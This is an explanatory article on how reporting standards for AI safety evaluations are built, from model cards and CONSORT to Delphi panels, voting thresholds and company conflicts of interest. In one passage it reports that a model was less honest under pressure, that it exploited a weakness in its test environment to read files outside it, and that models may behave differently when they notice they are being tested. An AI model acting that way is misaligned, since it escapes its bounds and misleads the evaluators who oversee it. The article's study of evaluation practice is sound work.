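# Consensus-built reporting standards for AI safety evaluations and model documentation

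## Safety evaluations, model reports and reporting guidelines

Reporting standards for AI safety evaluations are checklists of what a developer or outside tester should disclose about a model and its safety tests, so that people outside the company can judge the results. Their designers took much of the method from medicine, where researchers and journal editors have used reporting checklists since the 1990s. The AI checklists differ in what they cover and in who decided their contents, which was sometimes a few authors, sometimes a large panel of specialists, and in one recent case a group of government institutes.

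A safety evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model to find out whether it could cause harm, or is inclined to. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Evaluations for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add beforehand, such as making it decline certain requests.

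Many evaluations take the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological abilities of AI models, has question sets that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of agents that could serve as weapons. Some require the model to pick every correct option, and others require a written answer, which a grader marks against a list of criteria. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, SecureBio ran such tests on a version that stood in for the launch model, with OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, this version scored higher than any model the group had tested before on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. From these results and others, SecureBio concluded that the model was "highly capable" across all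 its biology benchmarks. Outsiders can check such a conclusion only to the extent that the tester documents the questions, the scoring and the test conditions.

### From the model card to the model report

Model reports grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with every trained model. It would set out the model's intended uses and its test scores, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, were concerned that people discovered a model's faults only after it was in use. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The paper's two sample cards cover a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that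 detects toxic comments, each with a single narrow job.

The format spread so widely that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse some 32,000 cards. Meanwhile, the models changed. A general-purpose language model has no short list of intended uses, and questions about its safety go well beyond differences in accuracy between groups. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Another complaint was that the model is the wrong unit to document, because the public receives it together with filters, tools and a product built around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the "system card" on the argument that risk arises in this whole system.

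Companies now use "model card", "system card" and "safety card" for much the same kind of document. The general term is model report, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) defines as a developer's public documentation of its safety testing for a newly deployed model.

The largest of these reports are now as long as books. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. Three months later, Mowshowitz described the next card as over 200 pages long, "as per usual". Such documents also change after publication. Two days after the June card came out, Anthropic posted a list of corrections. One changed the setting at which Fable 5 had done best in a business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort".

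NPR found that even long reports can give little detail about how testers reached their results. Many developers write far less. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The safety sections of these cards often contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and don't describe any tests.

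### Why a bare score is not enough

To see why those details matter, suppose a developer reports only that its new model scored 62% on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses.

A score of 62% on 100 questions can mean different things depending on whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. If they were on, the model may have refused 25 questions, which counted as wrong, and answered 62 of the other 75 correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted would then be 83%, and a user who bypassed the safeguards might get close to that on the whole set. If the safeguards were off, 62% may be the most that anyone could get out of the model. The developer may also have tested an earlier version than the one it released.

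The reader also needs a baseline score for comparison. A score of 62% is much more alarming if practising virologists average 40% on the same questions than if they average 90%. Scores also vary by chance. With 100 questions, the usual 95% margin of error on a score of 62% is about 9.5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100)), so an older model that scored 57% might not be worse.

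*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers professional guidance on the same topics. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government AI institutes. It recommends baselines because without one, readers can't tell whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor result. It also advises testers to record the model version, whether safeguards were on, how much reasoning effort the model could spend on each question, and which company's servers ran it, because the same model's abilities can differ materially between providers. Several of these choices are part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget and other means to bring out a model's full ability.

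Even the name of a test can be ambiguous. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known family of mathematics problems. The number is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, one benchmark in that family, as listed in the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score may come from different problems and a different scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues also examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.

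### Reporting guidelines and their origin in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem decades earlier. In a randomised clinical trial, chance alone decides which patients get the treatment, so that the groups are alike at the start. If doctors can steer healthier patients towards the new drug, it will look better than it is. *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency* describes a review by Hotopf and colleagues of 122 randomised trials of treatments for depression, in which only one report gave any details of how the researchers had randomised. It also cites evidence that trials with inadequate reporting on this point give estimates of the treatment effect that are biased by around 20%. Some of the other 121 trials may have been sound, but readers could not tell which.

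In 1994, two separate groups drew up proposals for better trial reports, which led to CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996. Its maintainers revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), opens with a line from the statistician Douglas Altman, that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". It lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should contain at a minimum, and provides a diagram for the flow of participants through the trial. The items include the source of the funding and the funder's role in the trial, and any important change the researchers made after the trial began, with the reason.

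CONSORT became the model for other reporting guidelines, and its success led to the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research), which started in 2006. *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research* (Simera, Moher and colleagues, 2010) describes the network as an international initiative to advance high-quality reporting of health research. The network keeps a public library of guidelines for different kinds of study, which by 2018 held more than 400, finished or in development, according to *Reporting guidelines*.

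In *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, the network's founders also explain how to develop a reporting guideline (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010). They define one as a checklist, flow diagram or text, developed using an explicit method, that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research. They argue that a process for reaching consensus should be a crucial part of that method. They had reason to insist on this, because a review of 81 existing guidelines had found that their development was often inadequate.

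AI researchers knew of this tradition from the start. Mitchell and colleagues compared their model card to TRIPOD, a medical reporting guideline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting checklist for dangerous-capability evaluations, cites CONSORT as an example of what a young field can gain from a common standard.

### Good reporting, good testing and safe models

A reporting guideline covers only the write-up. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations or of the conclusions about risk. Readers can easily forget this when a report scores well on a checklist.

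A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best should do this on different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise, the score reflects the tuning as well as the model. NAAIMES counts tuning on the final questions among the most common and consequential errors in elicitation. A rule against this error would govern how testing is done. The matching item in a reporting guideline would be "state which questions you used for tuning and which for the final score", and a tester who had made the error could fully satisfy that item by admitting it.

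*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on this principle. A report that said nobody had reviewed the evaluation, and justified the omission, received full marks for that item. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that it had received four business days to assess OpenAI's Astra model, although the agreement was for five, and that under the standard it follows at least 20 are often necessary. Disclosing this is good reporting, but the short testing time is a reason to put less weight on the results. Careful evaluations are also sometimes reported poorly, as one unexplained number in a table.

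A sound, well-reported test does not make a model safe. The findings may be bad. Anthropic disclosed in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Good findings may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. One reason is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave differently. OpenAI likewise cautions in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

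### What "consensus" can mean

If a checklist cannot show that the test or the model is sound, its authority must rest on something else, usually the claim that it covers what competent people agree a reader needs to know. Four quite different procedures are used to support that claim.

In a Delphi process, experts anonymously rate proposed items over several rounds and receive a summary of the group's answers between rounds. For the 2025 revision of CONSORT, 317 people rated the proposed changes on a five-point scale in the first round, and 290 were still taking part in the third. These votes did not determine the final text. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days, with anonymous polls that were only advisory and had no fixed threshold for agreement, and a small executive group then worked out the final wording. Outsiders can at least see how many people voted, how many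 dropped out and at what stage the voting ended.

Consultation is a lighter process in which a group of authors drafts the checklist, asks selected experts for comments, and decides which comments to adopt. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in this way. The advice may be excellent, but commenting on a draft does not mean endorsing the result, so readers cannot tell how many of the 23 experts would have endorsed it.

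A third approach is to collect existing recommendations. Reuel and colleagues began with 748 candidate papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations, which two reviewers sorted independently. Interviews with 12 practitioners then helped refine the result. Staufer and colleagues worked from 25 papers and ten interviews, and Dhar and colleagues worked from 68 papers. This can show that an idea recurs in the literature, but it is weaker evidence of agreement, because the people making the recommendations never had to choose between one another's proposals or say which they would give up.

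Institutions can also negotiate a common text. The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is the first such document from a network whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It deals mostly with how to run tests but includes points on what to record and report. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that agreement between institutes should make their evaluations easier to compare. The guidance carries weight because the bodies behind it run evaluations themselves. Its scope is narrow, and it leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results. The network says this is because new evaluators will probably start with automated question sets. Outsiders cannot tell whether the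 members could have agreed on the harder subjects.

Mitchell and colleagues presented the model card as their own proposal, not as a consensus standard. They said its list of sections was not exhaustive and invited developers to adapt it. McCaslin and colleagues describe the model card as the most widely adopted reporting format in the field.

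## Drafting the candidate items and choosing the panel

A Delphi panel rates items that other people have drafted. Those people usually choose the panel too, so they can shape a guideline a great deal before anyone votes.

COREQ+LLM, a planned reporting guideline, is a documented example of this stage. It extends COREQ, a 2007 checklist for studies based on interviews and focus groups. Researchers now use language models to transcribe interviews, label passages by topic and draft summaries, but the only COREQ item that applies to this work covers the software used to manage the data. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers intend to fill this gap.

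### Scope, steering committee and protocol

Fehring and colleagues first decided what COREQ+LLM would leave out. It will cover studies in which a language model does part of the research, but not studies that measure a model's accuracy or ask people what they think of AI. It also excludes other technologies, such as computer vision, because the team feared that a checklist for every kind of AI would be too complex and would make agreement harder. Anyone drafting a checklist for AI safety evaluations faces a similar choice. The item "State how many questions the model refused" suits a set of biology questions much better than a test in which a model works on a computer for several days. A wider scope means vaguer items, or more items that users have to mark as not applicable.

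The COREQ+LLM steering committee has six members, who also wrote the protocol. They compile the items, select and vet the panellists, decide when to stop the rating rounds, and choose up to 20 panellists for a final online meeting. They lead this meeting but do not vote at it. The organisers of *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies of publication and citation data, also selected their panel and stayed out of the rating. This stops organisers from voting for their own drafts but leaves them with a lot of power. The COREQ+LLM committee may still add, change or remove items after the panel finishes and a few researchers try out the checklist.

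The committee's membership therefore matters. Fehring and colleagues write that its members should reflect diverse regions and disciplines. The six come from disciplines ranging from clinical medicine to ethics, but all the institutions they list are in one German state, North Rhine-Westphalia.

A published protocol lets readers compare what the organisers planned with what they did. Fehring and colleagues also planned to list COREQ+LLM with the EQUATOR Network as a guideline under development, so that other groups would not start on the same work. They expected to publish the checklist by December 2025, but the team still called it "proposed" in its June 2026 literature review.

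### Where candidate items come from

*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review by Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), is the main source of candidate items. The team searched five databases, screened 4,201 records, found 75 studies that had used a language model for qualitative research, and recorded what each study left out. Fifty-six studies omitted all model settings. Thirty-four omitted whether the researchers had used the model through a website, through a programming interface or on their own machines. Ten omitted their prompts, and another 19 described them only in general terms. Each omission suggests an item, such as "give the full prompts".

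A count of omissions does not show which ones matter. Only 13 of the 75 studies reported the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. But people who use a chatbot through its website often can't set or see the temperature, so the panel still has to decide whether it belongs in a minimum list. The reviewers took some of their categories from earlier AI guidelines, such as TRIPOD-LLM, and added others as they read. If the earlier guidelines left something out, the reviewers may have missed it too.

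A bigger limitation for AI safety is that literature reviews cover only published work. A reviewer who compares many model reports will notice when one omits the number of attempts per task, but has no way to notice a step that every company takes and none mentions.

Asking experts first can help with this. For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), the organisers had a panel describe the pitfalls they knew of in testing surgical AI, then searched the literature for words such as "pitfall", "flaw" and "drawback". Panellists can also propose items during the process, although the organisers decide what happens to their suggestions. In the survey behind *Core Outcome Set-STAndardised Protocol Items*, a checklist for research protocols, panellists suggested 65 new items in the first round. The organisers removed duplicates, reviewed the suggestions and put ten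 forward for rating.

Language models can now do some of the drafting. Haas, Rinderknecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, worked with treatment guidelines for penile cancer, which often conflict. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted 157 recommendations from five guidelines, and merging those that overlapped left 68. The guidelines all supported 15 of these, so only the other 53 needed an expert vote. Recent publications supplied nine more questions that the guidelines did not address. Four outside specialists then checked the 62 candidates and accepted 61 unchanged and one after revision. This is good evidence that the items were usable but weaker evidence that the list was complete, because the specialists rated the items they were given and did not search for missing ones.

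Organisers should test the wording of the items before the first round. "State the model version" might mean a product name to one panellist and a dated snapshot to another, and if both vote yes, they have agreed to different things. Fehring and colleagues planned to test their items for clarity and relevance before the panel saw them. They also planned to have three to five researchers, including PhD students, apply the draft checklist to a relevant study or their own work at the end of the process. A safety checklist could be tested the same way, by having people who write model reports fill it in for a real model.

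### Recruiting the panel

Organisers define expertise in different ways. The COREQ+LLM committee planned to find candidates through publications, its own professional networks and suggestions from the first recruits, and to judge them on their publications, experience and recognised contributions. It wanted researchers, health professionals, journal editors, funders, policymakers, regulators and patient advocates, and aimed to invite at least 100 people. Purposive recruitment, which means choosing people for their particular knowledge or position, gives organisers control over the mix but makes it easy to miss people outside their networks.

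Open recruitment reaches some of those people. The GLOBAL organisers sent personal invitations and also circulated a public survey link through a scholarly society's mailing list, website and social media. However, people with strong views or time to spare are more likely to respond to an open invitation.

Some organisers set a recruitment target for each group, though they may not meet it. *Exploring methods the for selection and integration of stakeholder views* (Potter, Brookes and colleagues, 2016) examines a project to agree which results every trial of breast reconstruction should measure. The project got 40 breast surgeons against a target of 30, but only 21 of the 30 plastic surgeons it wanted, 20 of the 30 specialist nurses and 7 of the 10 psychologists, even though the team kept inviting people until it had nobody left to ask. If organisers then pool the votes, the group that was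 easiest to recruit has the most influence.

No formula sets the size of a Delphi panel, because the panel is not a random sample of a population. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* suggests about 10 to 30 people when they share one specialty. For a mixed panel, it suggests 30 or more, and sometimes 60 to 90, so that each group has enough members. Actual panels are often smaller. The paper cites a review of Delphi studies on healthcare quality in which the median panel had 17 members.

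Small panels can be easier to keep participating through every round. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), which deals with robots that remove blood clots, had 22 panellists, all of whom completed all three rounds. Twenty of them had attended a preparatory meeting. A charity representative who also attended declined to join the panel because they considered the exercise too technical. The surgical AI project started with 60 experts, and participation ranged from 46% to 70% over six rounds.

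Panellists often work for free. Neither COREQ+LLM nor GLOBAL offered money, though GLOBAL invited everyone who took part in its second round to become a co-author. People can accept unpaid work more easily if their employers let them do it during working hours. On an AI safety panel, that could favour staff of large companies over people from small charities.

### A panel of 272 AI experts

A Delphi study of AI risks shows who joins when organisers recruit widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. The study ranked risks rather than building a checklist, but the organisers of an AI safety checklist would probably approach many of the same people.

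Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Screening questions at the start of the survey enforced this, and 228 people met both criteria. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database of experts, nominations by participants, a public form for volunteers, and professional networks. They could track the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. This suggests that about 40% of the panel came through the public form and the networks. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

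Of the experts, 163 said they knew about the lack of transparency in AI systems, 155 about failures of governance, 120 about dangerous capabilities and 34 about environmental harm. Experts rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for risks in their own fields. The published breakdown by region covers 211 experts. Of these, 79% were from North America or Europe, while 17 people were from Asia and two from Africa. The breakdown by employer covers 227 experts, of whom 102 worked for universities, 54 for other research organisations and 12 for governments. Only nine, or 4%, worked for a frontier AI company (one that develops the most advanced models).

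Before the survey opened, six experts filled it in while thinking aloud. They found the $10 billion threshold for "catastrophic" harm too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but kept the $10 billion ceiling on the level below, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither level. They acknowledge this gap and chose to accept it rather than add another level.

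The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. If the people who drop out of a Delphi study are mostly those who disagree with the majority, agreement appears to grow even though nobody has changed their mind.

Saeri and colleagues pooled the ratings for each risk and did not report whether academics, officials and company staff rated it differently. Only nine participants came from frontier companies, so a comparison would have shown little. One result hints that the answers depend on who is asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th out of 24 risks when people with expertise in each risk rated severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose its top three concerns. The two questions were different, so the gap may have other causes.

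### Whether different panels reach different lists

Medical researchers have more direct evidence. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, a systematic review, cites studies in which ratings differed between medical specialties, and between mixed and single-specialty panels.

In the breast reconstruction project, the number of outcomes selected depended on how respondents were grouped. Potter and colleagues had 215 patients and 88 professionals score the same 34 possible outcomes of surgery from 1 to 9. They first pooled everyone's scores, ranked the outcomes by the share of people who gave the top score, and kept the top ten. When they instead made separate lists for patients and professionals and combined them, they had 12 outcomes, because the patients had added wound complications and unplanned further surgery. Separate lists for smaller groups,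 such as nurses or women under 45, brought the total to 18.

The pooled list was identical to the professionals' list, although patients outnumbered professionals by more than two to one. The priorities of smaller groups could also be left off the professionals' list. Sexual well-being was in the top ten for three of the four professions but not in the top ten for all professionals combined.

Some of this growth is arithmetic, since combining more top-ten lists can only make the total longer, and with seven psychologists chance plays a large part. All the lists also came from one survey, so the study does not show what separate panels would have decided after several rounds of discussion. It does show that organisers can change the result even if every vote stays the same. *The COMET Handbook*, a manual for projects of this kind, notes that researchers have rarely studied how a panel's make-up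 affects a Delphi process.

A panel drawn from one profession has narrower authority than a mixed one. The panel for *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* consisted of editors of anaesthesia and pain journals or their delegates, and included no specialists in AI or ethics. The paper states that its recommendations should be treated as the viewpoint of journal editors.

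### Company staff on the panel

The people who know most about unpublished practice in AI safety evaluations usually work for the companies whose reports the checklist will be used to judge, so organisers have to decide whether to give them a vote.

The main argument for including company staff on the panel is that they know things outsiders don't. OpenAI's staff, for example, were best placed to know how the stand-in that SecureBio tested differed from the released GPT-5.6 Sol, and what readers would need to know about the difference. Company staff also know which items they could complete. If a company tested several snapshots with a different computing budget for each, the item "State the computing budget for the test" will produce confusing answers or none. Companies may also be more willing to follow a checklist that their own staff helped to write.

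The argument against including AI company employees on the panel is that they have a reason to weaken the items. They could change "List every difference between the tested and the released model" to "Describe the tested model", which almost any existing report already satisfies. They could also block an item without a majority. Suppose 12 of 40 panellists work for AI companies and an item needs 75% support, or 30 votes. If 27 of the 28 outsiders but only two of the 12 employees support an item, it gets 29 votes and fails. A reader who sees only "72.5% support" would not know that the employees had blocked it.

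Comments can have as much effect as votes. Panellists in a Delphi process usually see one another's anonymous remarks between rounds. If someone writes that an item would reveal trade secrets, outsiders often can't check the claim, and they can't tell whether the writer's employer would have to comply.

Medical panels include people from industry, who made up 12% of the surgical AI panel and 14% of the thrombectomy panel. *The COMET Handbook* mentions a gout project that put company representatives and rheumatologists on a single panel. These cases are easier than AI safety evaluations because many of the other panellists had first-hand knowledge of their own. On the thrombectomy panel, 13 of 22 had performed or observed the procedure, but few academics have watched an AI company prepare a safety evaluation. Staff at government institutes, outside testers and former employees know something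 about how companies do this, but testers depend on the companies for access, and former employees may still hold shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity may free employees to vote against their employer's wishes, but it does not stop them from voting in the employer's interest, and reporting only totals makes such a pattern harder to detect. The study's disclosures are more useful. The five core researchers declared no competing interests and disclosed that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had funded the work and reviewed its design. Two of the co-authors outside the core team are listed as working for the bank.

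A stronger safeguard is to count each group's votes separately and publish the results. In the survey for *Core Outcome Set-STAndardised Protocol Items*, participants saw how each stakeholder group had scored every item before they rated it again. In the example above, separate counts would show 96% support among outsiders and 17% among company staff. Publishing them would sacrifice some anonymity, because colleagues may be able to guess who voted how if the panel has only a handful of employees.

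Organisers can also consult company staff without giving them a deciding vote, as STREAM's developers did. In a Delphi process, employees could suggest items and test whether they can fill in the draft, while other panellists decide what readers need to know. Employees would then help assess whether an item is feasible, which they are best placed to judge, but would not decide whether it is important, because they have a conflict of interest on that question.

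The COREQ+LLM protocol also allows the committee to record an item as contested and publish the reasons if the panel still cannot agree on it at the final meeting. An item that company staff had blocked would then stay on the public record, and readers could judge the objections themselves.

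## Rating rounds and the rule for agreement

After each rating round, the organisers apply a rule that turns the panel's ratings into decisions. They choose the rule themselves, and a small change to it can add or remove items.

### The origin of Delphi at RAND

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the years after the Second World War. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described an early experiment. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter. Their estimates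 moved closer together over the rounds.

The RAND researchers wanted the knowledge of a group without the pressures of a meeting, where people may defer to a senior or talkative colleague. A photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows participants in separate cubicles. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists anonymity, feedback between rounds and a statistic that expresses the group's opinion as basic features of the method. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it.

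In the classic form, panellists begin by writing down the issues they consider important. Developers of reporting guidelines usually start from a drafted list and often finish with a meeting. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) describe both as common modifications in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*.

The bomb problem also differed in that it had a right answer, although nobody could look it up. Whether a safety report should state how many attempts a model had at each task is partly a judgement about what readers need, and there is no true value to check the panel's average against.

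### One item through two rounds

Suppose 40 panellists rate the item "State how many attempts the model had at each task" on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means not important, 4 to 6 means important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means critical. The organisers announced beforehand that they would accept an item if at least 70% of panellists rated it 7 to 9 and under 15% rated it 1 to 3. The second condition excludes items that most panellists consider critical but a sizeable minority considers unimportant.

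In round one, 26 panellists rate the item 7 to 9, ten rate it 4 to 6 and four rate it 1 to 3. Support is 65% and opposition 10%, so the item narrowly misses the first condition and goes back to the panel.

Panellists can also explain their ratings. One might write that a model given ten attempts per task can look far more capable than a model given one. Another might object that some test software does not record the number of attempts. The organisers share these comments anonymously, along with a statistical summary of the ratings, and may remind each panellist of their own earlier rating.

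The summary usually includes some of the following statistics:

- The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are lined up from lowest to highest. With 40 ratings it is halfway between the 20th and the 21st.
- The interquartile range runs from the point a quarter of the way along that line to the point three quarters of the way along, so it covers the middle half of the ratings.
- The share rating 7 to 9 is the number of high ratings divided by the number of people who rated the item.

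For the item about attempts, panellists might read "median 7, interquartile range 5 to 8, 65% rated 7 to 9". The median sounds more favourable than the share, because a median of 7 needs only about half the panel to give a 7 or more. The interquartile range measures the spread of the ratings, not whether panellists consider the item critical. If all 40 panellists gave it a 5, the range would have zero width, and the panel would agree perfectly that the item is not critical.

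Six people do not answer round two. Of the 34 who do, 27 rate the item 7 to 9 and three rate it 1 to 3. Support is now 79% and opposition 9%, so the item passes. The result depends heavily on the threshold and on how the organisers count the six who did not answer.

| Count | Share rating 7 to 9 | At a 70% threshold | At an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, all 40 panellists | 26 of 40 (65%) | Fails | Fails |
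| Round two, the 34 who remained | 27 of 34 (79%) | Passes | Fails |
| Round two, if the six who left had all rated it below 7 | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | Fails | Fails |

With an 80% threshold, the item would have needed 28 votes from the 34, one more than it got. The last row shows how much the departures could matter. If all six people who left had rated the item below 7 in round one, its 26 original supporters would have made up 76% of the remaining 34, and the item would have passed even if nobody had changed their mind. A reader who sees only the final 79% cannot tell whether the comments persuaded people or the critics left. The organisers can find out by checking how the six rated the item in round one.

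Losses of this size are normal. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies. Among those whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first. The review also cites an experiment by Boel and colleagues in which the response rate was 61% when the organisers invited everyone to every round, and 46% when they invited only those who had answered the previous one.

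### When to stop

After round two, the organisers can end the process, hold another round or take the unresolved items to a meeting. Some decide the number of rounds in advance, while others continue until enough items pass or the ratings stop changing much.

Ratings can stop changing while panellists still disagree. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn against adding rounds to try to force agreement when panellists have solid reasons for different answers. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* adds that frustrated participants may agree just to end the process.

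The usual advice is to run three rounds, but there is little evidence for it. In one experiment that Rowe and Wright cite, the quality of the group's estimates rose until the fourth round and then levelled off. In another, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell.

The final meeting usually brings together a much smaller group to settle the wording and decide on disputed items. Members can ask one another what they mean, which is hard to do in a questionnaire. But they also know who is arguing for what, so the pressures that Delphi was meant to remove can return. An anonymous vote after the discussion only partly solves this.

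### How studies define agreement

There is no standard threshold for agreement. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, most often as a percentage of panellists in agreement. The median threshold was 75%. In 86 studies, the researchers concluded that they had achieved consensus, but only 42 of these studies had specified a threshold in advance.

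Organisers who set the threshold after seeing the votes can choose one that gives them the checklist they wanted. In the example, an organiser could choose 75% if they liked the item about attempts or 80% if they disliked it, and either threshold would look respectable. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* compares fixing the stopping conditions in advance to fixing a hypothesis and an acceptable error rate before an experiment.

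More recent practice is not much clearer. Among the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 87 used a threshold of 70%, 49 used 75% and 67 used 80%. In 61% of the studies, the paper did not report when the organisers had defined consensus, and in 46% the reason for stopping was unclear. These figures probably make reporting look better than it is, because the reviewers included only papers that gave some criterion for consensus and were recognisably about a Delphi process.

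The same percentage threshold can also mean different things on different scales. Schifano and Niederberger describe how Lange and colleagues compared three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most agreement and the five-point scale the least. This may be partly because the number of points that counted as agreement differed between scales. Under a rule that accepts any rating from 7 to 9, for example, three points count as agreement.

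### DECIDE-AI

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small, early studies in which doctors use an AI system to help make decisions about real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, with an unusually detailed record of how it was developed.

Before recruiting, the organisers defined 20 stakeholder groups, including clinicians, engineers, patients' representatives, regulators and people who pay for healthcare. In round one, 123 people completed the questionnaire. In round two, 138 did, 110 from round one and 28 new participants. Across both rounds, 151 experts from 18 countries took part.

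Round one began with four open questions about what a report should contain. Two researchers, working separately, identified 109 themes in the answers, which ran to nearly 44,000 words. The panellists then rated 54 draft items on the nine-point scale, made 228 comments and proposed 64 new items. The organisers excluded two sets of ratings that arrived late and one from a person they suspected had read the scale backwards.

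They calculated the median, the interquartile range and the shares of high and low ratings for each stakeholder group. The 123 people were divided into 20 groups averaging about six people each, so one person could shift a group's result considerably.

After round one, the organisers left nine items unchanged and reworded or expanded 22. They merged or split another 21 to make 13. They also dropped two items and added nine, for a total of 53. Both dropped items concerned health economics, which participants described in many comments as a separate kind of evaluation. They were also the only items with a median rating below 7. Their median was 6, with an interquartile range from 2 to 9, so opinion was sharply divided.

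The other 52 items all had a median of 7 or more. Panellists rated each item separately and did not have to give up one to keep another, so they could easily agree that almost everything on a carefully drafted list was important. The comments from round one seem to have shaped the list more than the scores did.

Most items in round two had new wording, and a fifth of the panel had not taken part before. A change in an item's score could therefore reflect better wording, different raters or a change of mind.

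Sixteen people then met online on three days in June 2021. For each item they saw the Delphi results, discussed it and voted anonymously. An item needed 80% of the votes, not counting blanks and abstentions, a threshold the organisers had set beforehand. If all 16 voted, it took 13 votes to include an item and four to block it. The final checklist has 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 subitems, and ten general items that would suit most kinds of study. The number of items fell from 53 to 27 partly because related entries were grouped as subitems of a single item rather than cut.

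Another 16 experts, who had not been at the meeting, then commented on whether the AI items were clear and usable. The organisers changed some of the wording in response, and the group from the meeting approved the final text. DECIDE-AI is therefore based on advice from 151 people and votes by the 16 at the meeting.

### The Coalition for Health AI checklist

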